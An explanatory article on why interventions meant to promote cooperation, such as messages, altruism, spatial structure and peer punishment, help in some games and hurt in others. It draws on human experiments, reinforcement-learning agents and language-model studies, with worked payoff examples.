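# Why interventions that promote cooperation in one multi-agent environment reduce it in another

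## Games, interventions and what counts as a sign reversal

A social dilemma is a situation in which individual incentives conflict with the outcome that is best for the group. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers study such situations as games and look for changes that get the players to cooperate, such as messages, punishment, fines, more information or different training. A change that helps in one game can do harm in another. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) put language models into high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games. On average, a message announcing that the other side meant to cooperate raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff. But in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the same message raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%.

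An *environment* here means a game or task together with its payoffs, players, information, length and rules. An *intervention* is a change to the rules, the agents or their training that is meant to raise cooperation. A *sign reversal* occurs when the same intervention improves a stated outcome in one environment and worsens it in another.

### Three two-player games

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment, which is unrelated to players punishing one another). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). How these four payoffs rank determines which game it is.

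A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other. Neither player can then gain by changing only their own choice, but the outcome may still be bad for both.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and A's payoff first in each cell:

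| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Defecting is the best response either way, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

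The Stag Hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Its payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, for example R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best response is now to copy the other player. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the difficulty is trusting the other hunter to turn up.

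Chicken, also known as Snowdrift or Hawk–Dove, has the order T > R > S > P. Take T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, where cooperating means swerving:

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each player's best response is to do the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other drives straight, and a third in which both choose at random with the right odds.

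Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, sort these games by the motive for defecting. Greed is present when T > R, because a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. Fear is present when P > S, because a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the same scheme but checks the inequalities for each player separately, which extends it to games where the two players face different payoffs.

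This is already enough to predict a reversal. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. The expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting, using the numbers above, is:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: 3p − [5p + (1 − p)] = −1 − p
- Stag Hunt: 5p − [3p + (1 − p)] = 3p − 1
- Chicken: [3p + (1 − p)] − 5p = 1 − 3p

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p is above one third in the Stag Hunt and when p is below one third in Chicken. The thresholds match only because of the particular numbers used here, but the opposite directions hold generally. As p rises, the expected advantage of cooperating over defecting changes with slope R − T + P − S, which the payoff order makes positive in every Stag Hunt and negative in every Chicken. Anything that makes a player more confident that the other will cooperate should therefore encourage cooperation in the Stag Hunt and discourage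 it in Chicken. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it should have no effect on a player who cares only about payoffs.

Some experiments with language models fit this rather well. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study of a four-player Stag Hunt in which one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models. In the Chicken scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, firmer assurance led to more crashes, from 26% of cases after a mere statement of intent to 38% after news that the other party had signed a binding contract to swerve. In the contract case, each model read that the other side was bound but was not bound itself. A contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have made a crash impossible.

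### Games for groups

The standard design for experiments with more than two players is the public goods game. Each of N players holds some tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by M and divides it equally among the players, so each contributed token returns M/N tokens to the player who gave it. When M is greater than 1 but smaller than N, every contribution raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own.

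CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version, has four players with 20 tokens each and M = 1.6. The individual return is 1.6/4 = 0.4, and a player's income in a round is

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20 tokens and the group has 80. If everyone contributes everything, each player receives 32 and the group has 128. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, total contributions fall from 80 to 60, the three contributors get 24 each, and the free-rider gets 20 + 24 = 44. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 12 tokens and the other three lose 8 each, so the group's total falls by 12 to 116.

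When players share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, they cooperate by limiting how much they take. *From self-interest to collective action* describes an experiment in which each player extracts between 1 and 30 units from a shared stock that refills every round. A player who takes a bigger share of the haul gets a bigger share of the group's payoff, so self-interest favours taking as much as possible. But if the group takes too much, the resource collapses and everyone gets zero.

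Public goods games and fisheries involve the same tension between individual and group, but a player who does nothing is free-riding in a public goods game and conserving fish in a fishery. An intervention that makes agents more timid, or worse at the task, could therefore appear to reduce cooperation in the first and increase it in the second without changing their willingness to cooperate. This is a reason to test interventions in both kinds of game. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of environments for agents that learn by trial and error, includes both.

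### Reversals and their look-alikes

An intervention's effect in one environment is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it:

effect = outcome with the intervention − outcome without it.

A sign reversal requires a positive effect in one environment and a negative effect in another, on the same outcome. The last condition is easy to neglect. A crash rate, for instance, has no counterpart in the Stag Hunt, so a comparison between Chicken and the Stag Hunt has to use something both games have, such as total payoff. (A crash gives the lowest total in Chicken, so the extra crashes do count against the message on that measure.)

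Medical researchers have faced the same problem, because a drug may help some patients more than others or harm some of them. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* distinguishes a *quantitative* interaction, where the treatment helps every subgroup but by different amounts, from a *qualitative* one, where it helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. A sign reversal is a qualitative interaction in which the treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

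A smaller effect of the same sign is much less troubling than a reversal, but it is also harder to define. Suppose an intervention raises cooperation from 10% to 20% in one game and from 60% to 75% in another. The second effect is larger in percentage points (15 against 10) but smaller as a ratio (1.25 against 2), so which effect is weaker depends on the scale. A reversal doesn't have this problem, because an increase in cooperation is an increase on either scale.

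*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports effects that differ across games only in size. Communication between language model agents raised the average payoff by between 0.404 and 1.036 points per agent per round in all four games tested: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony, a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Snowdrift is another name for Chicken, so this result seems to conflict with the crashes. The most likely explanation is that the environments differ in more than their payoff order. These agents played over many rounds, whereas the models in the crash scenarios made a single choice after reading a scripted promise. Talk can also help in Chicken if it settles who will yield.

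An environment is defined by its players as well as its payoff matrix and number of rounds. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave language model agents different personalities and had them play one-shot games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages in ordinary language clearly reduced cooperation when the two agents had different personalities and increased it when both were selfish.

Sampling noise can also make an effect appear to reverse. Suppose an intervention promotes cooperation equally in ten environments, and in each the true effect is only as large as the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the sampling error). Each estimate then has about a 16% chance of being negative, and the chance that at least one of the ten is negative is about 82%. One negative estimate among ten is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence of a reversal.

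Requiring statistical significance removes most of these flukes. A significant result that points the wrong way is called a *type S error*, an idea that the statisticians Gelman and Carlin proposed and that *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains. How common these errors are depends on power, the probability that an experiment detects a true effect. In the two-group comparisons of *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, type S errors exceeded 1% of significant results only when power was below 20%, and almost none occurred when it was above 70%. A significant reversal from a reasonably large experiment is therefore unlikely to be a sampling accident, though it may have other faults.

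The remaining case that only looks like a sign reversal involves two outcomes in a single environment, which can move in opposite directions. The *cooperation rate* is how often, or how much, agents choose the action labelled cooperative. *Welfare* is the total payoff of everyone counted, after the costs of the intervention. In the earlier public goods game with one free-rider, contributions total 60 and the group has 116 tokens. If one contributor pays 2 tokens to take 6 from the free-rider, who responds by contributing 10, contributions rise to 70 and the cooperation rate rises from 75% to 87.5%. But each extra token contributed adds only 0.6 to the group's total, so the 10 tokens add 6 while the punishment removes 8, and welfare falls to 114.

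Something similar happens with people. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a punishment experiment with 360 conditions in which average contributions rose from 73% to 80%, while efficiency, a measure of group earnings, fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

In Chicken, more cooperation may not raise welfare, even without costs. In the matrix above, two drivers who swerve get 3 + 3 = 6 between them, and one who swerves and one who does not get 1 + 5 = 6, so the second cooperator adds nothing to the total. (Leibo and colleagues would not count this matrix as a social dilemma, since they require 2R > T + S.) Cobben and colleagues found such a tie in about a third of their 379 Chicken scenarios, and in another 6% the total was higher when only one player cooperated.

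An average over environments can hide all of this at once. The figures below are invented:

| Environment | Cooperation rate, without → with | Welfare per player, without → with | Welfare effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% → 70% | 10.0 → 16.0 | +6.0 (0.5) |
| B | 50% → 55% | 12.0 → 13.0 | +1.0 (0.3) |
| C | 60% → 40% | 14.0 → 11.0 | −3.0 (0.5) |
| D | 45% → 44% | 11.0 → 10.6 | −0.4 (1.0) |
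| E | 50% → 75% | 12.0 → 10.5 | −1.5 (0.4) |
| **Average** | **49% → 57%** | **11.8 → 12.2** | **+0.4** |

On average (bottom row), the intervention raises both cooperation and welfare, but without A the average for welfare would be about −1.0. B shows a smaller effect than A with the same sign. C is a sign reversal on both outcomes. D looks like a mild reversal, but with a standard error of 1.0 the true effect could easily be a gain as large as B's. In E people cooperate much more but end up poorer, so E counts as a reversal against A if the stated outcome is welfare, but not if it is the cooperation rate.

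### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from studies of people, reinforcement learning agents and language models, and "the same intervention" means something slightly different for each.

In experiments with people, the researcher changes the rules and pays the participants. Alsobay and colleagues tied pay to individual earnings in the game, so participants could make money by free-riding. The researcher cannot control what else participants care about, so someone who dislikes unfairness may be playing a game with different payoffs from those in the instructions.

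Reinforcement learning agents start out knowing nothing and learn by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of them for 40 million steps in small video-game worlds. In one, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival from play. The game has no action labelled "defect", so the researchers used the rate of beam firing as their measure of defection. They then matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones and averaged the rewards to estimate R, P, S and T. Payoff matrices in this kind of work are therefore measured, and they depend on which agents the researchers chose to represent cooperation and defection. An intervention can also change the agent itself, by altering its reward or how it learns, which no experimenter can do to a person.

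Language model agents act on written instructions, so the wording is part of their environment. In a scenario from Cobben and colleagues, each side reads a story of about 300 words, the payoffs exist only in the text, and an intervention is a short passage added at the end. Changing the presentation produced a sign reversal. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 47 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rose by 18 points in a game where the players only had to pick the same option.

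Language models have one advantage here because they can read the rules of any game that someone can describe, so researchers can hold the agent fixed and change only the environment. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that developers must build a reinforcement learning agent for a particular mechanism, which makes it hard to define "the same" agent under a different one. But a language model may not stay available for long. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, and providers withdrew two of them before the team could repeat its runs.

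## Payoff order, altruism and local interaction

### Beliefs and best responses

Many interventions work by making a player more confident that the other will cooperate. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to this. No value of q makes cooperating worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the Stag Hunt and Chicken each have a value at which the player is indifferent:

q* = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

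With the matrices above, q* is the one-third threshold from before: cooperating pays above it in the Stag Hunt and below it in Chicken.

Now suppose that an intervention raises q from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Game | Gain from cooperating at q = 0.3 | Gain at q = 0.7 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | −0.1 | +1.1 | changes from defect to cooperate |
| Chicken | +0.1 | −1.1 | changes from cooperate to defect |
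| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1.3 | −1.7 | stays at defect |

If the intervention works on both players, the total payoff in the Stag Hunt rises from 2 to 10, but in Chicken it falls from 6 to 0, because two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will crash. If it works on only one player, the persuaded hunter goes after the stag alone and gets 0 instead of 1, although the total rises from 2 to 3. In Chicken the total stays at 6, but the persuaded driver gets 5 of it.

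The starting belief matters as much as the size of the change. If players always choose the better option, raising q from 0.4 to 0.7 doesn't affect their choices in any of the three games, because 0.4 is already above the threshold. Real people and language models are less exact, so their behaviour would probably shift gradually around the threshold. Still, an experiment may find no effect in Chicken because its players were already confident at the start.

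Economists call the actions in a game *strategic complements* when more cooperation by others makes cooperating more attractive, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes cooperating less attractive. The Stag Hunt has complements and Chicken has substitutes. (With the numbers used here the Prisoner's Dilemma has substitutes too, but this makes no difference because the gain from cooperating never gets above zero.)

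The distinction also determines what happens when an intervention reaches only part of a population. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses the same Chicken matrix and shows that a population in which one third cooperate is stable. If 90 drivers meet at random and 30 of them swerve, a safety campaign might get 20 of the 90 to swerve every time. Driving straight then has a higher payoff for the other 70, and they adjust until the total is back at 30. In a Stag Hunt with 90 hunters, one third is a tipping point. If 25 of them hunt stag, stag hunting has a lower payoff than hare hunting and dies out. If a campaign brings in another 10, the total passes 30 and everyone else has a reason to join.

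### Altruism

An altruist with weight α adds α times the other player's payoff to their own before choosing. At α = 0 the player is selfish, and at α = 1 both payoffs count equally. (Reward sharing among trained agents applies the same idea.) For the three matrices, the gain from cooperating, as the altruist sees it, becomes:

| Game | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
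| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3α − 2 | 4α − 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5α + 2 | 2α − 1 |
| Chicken | 2α − 2 | 5α + 1 |

Every entry increases with α, so for any fixed belief about the other player, more altruism strengthens the reason to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does once α exceeds 2/3. In the Stag Hunt, the threshold q* falls from 1/3 to 1/6 at α = 0.2, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium when α exceeds 1/2. In the Chicken equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each driver's chance of swerving rises from 1/3 to 7/9 as α goes from 0 to 1/2, which cuts the crash rate from 44% to 5%.

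In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with α between 1/4 and 2/3 prefers to cooperate with a defector, because the 5 points this gives the other player are worth the sacrifice, but still prefers to exploit a cooperator. These are the best responses in Chicken. At α = 1/2 the gain from cooperating is 1 − 1.5q, which falls from 0.55 at q = 0.3 to −0.05 at q = 0.7. The reassurance that had no effect on selfish players therefore stops moderately altruistic ones from cooperating. Experimenters seldom know how much their participants care about each other, so they usually can't predict from the payoff matrix alone whether a message will increase or reduce cooperation.

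*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* shows when altruism raises or lowers the altruists' own payoffs in symmetric games. As players put more weight on each other's payoffs, their material payoffs rise or stay level if the equilibrium strategies are stable, and fall or stay level if the strategies are definitely unstable. The Stag Hunt has a definitely unstable equilibrium at q*, where both players randomise. Selfish players get 1.67 each there, whereas players with α = 0.2 get 1.25, because fewer of them need to hunt stag before the others are indifferent. But no group would remain at q*, since a slight excess of stag or hare hunters would lead everyone to hunt the same animal. Altruism lowers q*, which makes mutual cooperation easier to reach, so comparing equilibrium payoffs alone would be misleading here.

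### Altruists who cannot punish

When players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating, and altruism weakens that threat. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals.

The Prisoner's Dilemma matrix shows how this can reverse the effect of altruism. Suppose player A has α = 0.3 and player B is selfish. In a single round, B defects. A values cooperating at 1.5 (0 plus 0.3 × 5) and defecting at 1.3 (1 plus 0.3 × 1), so A cooperates. The material payoffs are 0 for A and 5 for B. Two selfish players would get 1 each, so A's altruism raises the total from 2 to 5.

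If the game is repeated indefinitely, two selfish players can sustain mutual cooperation by each threatening to defect forever after a betrayal, provided they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Their total is then 6 per round. A cannot credibly make this threat, because A would rather keep cooperating even after B starts defecting. B knows this, so B defects and gets 5 every round instead of 3. A gets 0, which makes the total 5. Replacing a selfish player with the altruistic A therefore raises the total by 3 points in the one-shot game but lowers it by 1 point per round in the repeated game.

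This depends on the selfish pair reaching an agreement, which repetition makes possible but doesn't guarantee. Altruism makes agreements harder to enforce, but patient players can solve this with a different agreement. If a betrayal leads to two rounds of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation, A has a selfish reason to carry out the punishment, because giving in would start the two rounds again. This works if both players value the next round at least about 62% as much as the current one.

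According to *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, an altruist who expects to be exploited may also take undesirable actions to discourage it. For example, a parent who expects to bail out a spendthrift child might tie up the family's money where nobody can use it well.

The order of moves also matters, and economists have two opposing results on when an altruist should act. The rotten kid theorem implies that the altruist gets the best outcome by moving last, because a selfish child who knows that a parent will later share out the family's income has a reason to maximize it. The Samaritan's dilemma implies that the altruist should move first, because people who expect to be helped later have less reason to look after themselves. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, finds that neither result holds in general. An altruist who moves first can reach the best outcome only if, at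 the margin, a selfish agent's action affects only that agent's own payoff. An altruist who moves last can reach it only if the selfish agent cannot manipulate the price of their own payoff, meaning how much it costs the altruist to make that agent better off. The same altruist could therefore do well in one family and badly in another because they give the money at a different time.

### Altruism in traffic

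Altruism can do harm even when everyone is equally altruistic and no one is exploited. The clearest examples come from *congestion games*, in which players choose resources, such as roads or computers, that cost each user more as more players choose them. Researchers often summarise such games by the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is efficient.

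*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) examines how altruism changes this ratio. Each player minimises (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost. In a congestion game, this equals their own cost plus α times everyone else's, so α means the same as before. The table gives the worst ratio over all games in each class.

| Class of game | Price of anarchy | Selfish (α = 0) | Fully altruistic (α = 1) |
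|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Linear congestion games where everyone picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Sharing the cost of facilities among n players | n/(1 − α) | n | no upper limit |
| Utility games, where players' choices have diminishing returns for the group | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first class, altruism makes the worst case worse. In the second it removes the inefficiency altogether, at least when players do not randomise. (If they do, equilibria costing almost twice the minimum exist at every level of altruism.)

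An example from Chen and colleagues shows what goes wrong. At α = 1, it reduces to three drivers, three main roads and three side roads. A main road takes 2 minutes per car on it, and a side road takes 1 minute per car. Each driver can take a short route of one main road and one side road, or a long route of two main roads and one side road. If all three take their short routes, no two drivers share a road and each trip takes 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries two cars, each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, and the total is 27.

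Suppose everyone is on the long route, for a combined travel time of 27 minutes. A driver who switches to the short route finds two other cars on its main road and one on its side road, so the trip takes 6 + 2 = 8 minutes. This saves the driver a minute but adds a minute to the others' combined time. A selfish driver switches anyway. The remaining two then gain by switching as well, and the combined time falls to 9 minutes, the only stable outcome for selfish drivers who each stick to one route. A fully altruistic driver has no reason to switch first, because the combined time would still be 27 minutes. (If the main roads took slightly less than 2 minutes per car, the altruist would strictly prefer to stay.) The combined time improves only after the second and third drivers follow, so a group of altruists can remain on the long route.

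The same trap occurs in cost sharing. Suppose ten people split the 20-dollar cost of a facility when another one, just as good, costs 1 dollar in total. Anyone who leaves alone pays 1 dollar instead of 2 but raises the other nine people's combined bill by 2 dollars. Someone with α = 1/2 is indifferent and may stay with the group out of loyalty. Ten selfish people would all leave and end up paying 10 cents each.

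The trap disappears when each player picks a single resource from a common list. In any inefficient arrangement, at least one player can then improve the outcome by switching resources, and a full altruist is willing to switch. The trap therefore depends on whether players can improve the outcome one at a time or have to move together.

The price of anarchy measures only the worst equilibrium of the worst game, so a rise in it does not show that altruism usually does harm. More altruism tends to make more arrangements stable, including good ones. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues prove that the *best* equilibrium has a cost at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Altruists should therefore do well if they can agree on where to start, but may be stuck with a bad arrangement if they inherit one.

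The results change again when traffic consists of very many drivers who each have a negligible effect on congestion. Here the price of anarchy falls as drivers become more altruistic, according to earlier work described in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013). But a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can do worse than an entirely selfish population. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) considers benevolent self-driving cars that share the roads with selfish human commuters. Brown compares congestion with and without the altruists, which suits the question of sign reversals better than the price of anarchy does. On road networks built by joining routes end to end or side by side, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic and vanishes as the share approaches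 zero or one. The harm also increases with how steeply travel times rise with traffic. A successful trial in which every car is altruistic could thus be a poor guide to what happens when only half are. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that guarantee an improvement on the same kind of network.

### Interaction with neighbours

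So far, every player has been equally likely to meet every other. Another way to promote cooperation is to let players interact only with their neighbours, for example on a grid where each player has four or eight. In the usual model, players use a fixed strategy for a round, compare their total payoffs with their neighbours', and sometimes copy a neighbour who earned more.

This can protect cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wang, Murks and colleagues (2011) explain in *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* that when cooperators form compact clusters, those in the interior are shielded from defectors. For example, consider a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors on a grid where each player has eight neighbours. With the payoffs from the matrix above, the cooperator in the centre earns 8 × 3 = 24. A cooperator in the middle of a side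 has five cooperating neighbours and earns 15. The defector directly facing that cooperator exploits three cooperators and gets 1 from each of five defectors, earning 20 in total.

Whether the block survives depends on how players copy. Under *unconditional imitation*, each player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff if it is higher than their own. Every cooperator in the block is next to the centre, whose 24 is the highest payoff nearby, so none of them switches. The defectors outside have no better-paid cooperator next to them, so they don't switch either, and the block stays as it is. Under the *replicator rule*, each player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. A cooperator on the side of the block, with 15 points, may look at the defector with 20 and switch. No defector switches the other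 way, so the block starts to lose cooperators.

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, clusters protect cooperators only when the cost of cooperating is small relative to the benefit. When the cost is larger, cooperators die out, as the online tutorial EvoLudo shows.

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in Chicken. They compared a grid with a well-mixed population under the replicator rule. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) recounts that the grid increased cooperation somewhat when the temptation to defect was low but reduced it when the temptation was medium or high. The Chicken matrix above belongs to the family of games Hauert and Doebeli studied, and its temptation is in the upper half of their range. Their result surprised people because Chicken usually favors cooperators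 more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, and because a 1996 study by Killingback and Doebeli had found that a grid increased cooperation in Chicken.

Roca and colleagues explain the harm with an argument that closely parallels the belief threshold. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators that a player meets equals the share in the whole population. On a grid, cooperators cluster, so players next to cooperators tend to have more of them around than the population average. The effect resembles a rise in q. (A signal that two players are similar can create a comparable correlation without a grid.)

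A well-mixed Stag Hunt population with 30% cooperators is below the one-third threshold and ends in universal defection. On a grid, some neighbourhoods will contain 40% or more cooperators by chance, and cooperation can spread from there. In Chicken, players keep adjusting until cooperators make up about a third of their neighbourhoods. If clustering makes the local share higher than the overall share, the overall share must settle below a third. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no threshold, so the same change in local shares has no effect. This simplified account assumes that clustering raises every local share, but it gives the right direction for the effects under the replicator rule.

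To test how general the pattern is, Roca and colleagues simulated 1,681 games with 10,000 players, running each game 100 times. They varied the network and the rule players used to update their strategies. With the replicator rule, grids with six or eight neighbours strongly promoted cooperation in the Stag Hunt, inhibited it less strongly in Chicken and did almost nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With unconditional imitation, the same grids promoted cooperation in all three. Killingback and Doebeli had used unconditional imitation, which explains the conflict over Chicken. The best-known success of spatial structure, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore also depends on a particular copying rule, as the three-by-three block suggests.

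| How players update on the grid | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | strong increase | smaller decrease | almost no effect |
| Unconditional imitation | increase | increase | increase |

The number of neighbours on a square grid mattered because it determines how many of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. With four neighbours, no such pairs are connected, while with eight, about 43% are. These connections make a new cooperator likely to border several members of the cluster that converted it, which helps the cluster grow. Without them, a grid promoted cooperation little more than a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours.

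Roca and colleagues also disagree with an earlier survey of the same games by Hauert, which found that the benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly depends on the update rule. Hauert's simulations ran for 48 steps, while theirs ran for 10,000, and they report that populations of the size simulated need well over 1,000 steps to settle. This seems like a good reason to prefer the later results, at least for rules with random copying, where clusters grow and shrink slowly.

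Players can also work out their best response instead of copying anyone. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues put such players on a grid in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*. Each player assumes that their neighbours will not change, and defects if the share who cooperate is above a threshold. When temptation was low (a threshold of 0.8), the grid reduced cooperation from the 80% expected in a well-mixed population to about 70%. When temptation was high (a threshold of 0.2), it raised cooperation from 20% to about 30%. This pattern is the reverse of what Hauert and Doebeli had found.

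For the Chicken matrix used here, with its threshold of one third, Sysi-Aho and colleagues calculate that cooperators should make up between one third and one half of players on a grid where each player has eight neighbours, compared with one third in a well-mixed population. Their simulations stayed within the calculated limits at every level of temptation. The same grid and payoffs can therefore leave cooperation below its well-mixed level when players imitate, but at or above it when they respond to what they see. Predicting how a network will affect software agents requires knowing how those agents revise their behaviour, which the payoff matrix does not specify.

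Some additions to the basic model seem to increase cooperation in more than one game. Wang and colleagues let a player's success depend partly on the average payoff of its neighbours, and report more cooperation in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Cooperation was highest when the player's own payoff and the neighbours' average counted equally. When only the higher of the two counted, cooperators died out in one of the Prisoner's Dilemma examples.

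A more recent model, in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026), lets agents choose whom to cooperate with. Each agent sends one of 100 signals, some of which reduce its payoff more than others, and decides whether to cooperate based on the signal it receives. The signals have no fixed meaning. Successful agents pass on both their signalling habits and their responses, with occasional mutations. All three games use the payoff matrices above.

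In well-mixed populations, this was enough to sustain partial cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and nearly full cooperation in the Stag Hunt. Moving the agents to a 40-by-40 grid raised cooperation substantially in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperation was already high, the grid mainly made it more stable.

Abolhasani and colleagues attribute the benefit in Chicken to conventions that form in each neighbourhood. Neighbouring agents come to treat the same signals as a reason to cooperate. They are less likely to cooperate with an outsider who has a different signal, which makes a cluster harder to exploit. In the older models, a cooperator cooperated with everyone, including the defectors at the edge of its cluster.

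Signalling may not fully explain why this result differs from Hauert and Doebeli's, because the models also differ in how strategies spread. Here a new agent inherits its strategy from the previous occupant of its site or one of the four neighbours, with a strong bias towards those that earned more. The update rule mattered a lot in the simulations by Roca and colleagues, so a fair test would run this model on the same grid with and without signals, under its original update rule, unconditional imitation and the replicator rule.

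## Peer punishment in public goods games

Unlike altruism and reassurance, peer punishment uses up money, because one player pays to make another poorer. Researchers have disagreed for more than two decades about whether the extra cooperation it produces is worth the cost.

### The accounting

Suppose that the option to punish leads a group to contribute ΔC more coins, and that its members spend s coins on punishing one another. Each extra coin in the common fund turns into M coins, a gain of M − 1 for the group. Each coin spent on punishing is gone, and it also takes k coins from the target. The group's total earnings therefore change by

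(M − 1) × ΔC − (1 + k) × s.

If punishment raises total contributions by 20 coins, and each coin spent on punishing takes k = 3 coins from the punished player, then each coin spent costs the group 4. With a multiplier of M = 1.6, the extra contributions produce a net gain of 12 coins, so the group breaks even when it spends 3 coins on punishment. With M = 4, the net gain is 60 coins and the group breaks even at 15.

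The temptation to free-ride may be the same in both cases. With M = 1.6 and four players, or M = 4 and ten players, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each coin, so a free-rider gains 12 coins by withholding 20. But the group of ten has five times as much to gain from stopping free-riding.

Whether punishment leaves the group better off also depends on how long its effect lasts. In the group of four, the others spend 4 coins to take away the free-rider's 12, which costs the group 16. If the free-rider then contributes everything for one round, the group earns 12 more but is still down by 4. If the change lasts two rounds, the group is ahead by 8. The group loses no coins to punishment if the threat alone is enough to prevent free-riding.

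Stronger punishment can reduce or increase a group's losses, depending on how people use it. If a group always punishes until the free-rider has lost 12 coins, it loses 24 coins in total when k = 1 and only 15 when k = 4. But if it always spends 4 coins on punishing, it loses 8 coins when k = 1 and 20 when k = 4.

### Contributions rise, but do earnings?

In the standard experiment, players contribute, see what each of the others gave, and then decide whether to pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Fehr and Gächter (1999) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that people punished free-riders heavily even though punishing cost them money and brought no material benefit. Punishment was heavier the further a free-rider fell below the group's standard.

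The effect on contributions was large. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) estimated it at 1.65 standard deviations in groups that stayed together for ten rounds, and 1.35 when players changed groups every round. Across 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries, they found an average effect of 0.77, or 0.57 after adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished. Some of the individual estimates are negative, but only one has a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero, which could easily be chance. These figures measure contributions without subtracting the cost of punishing.

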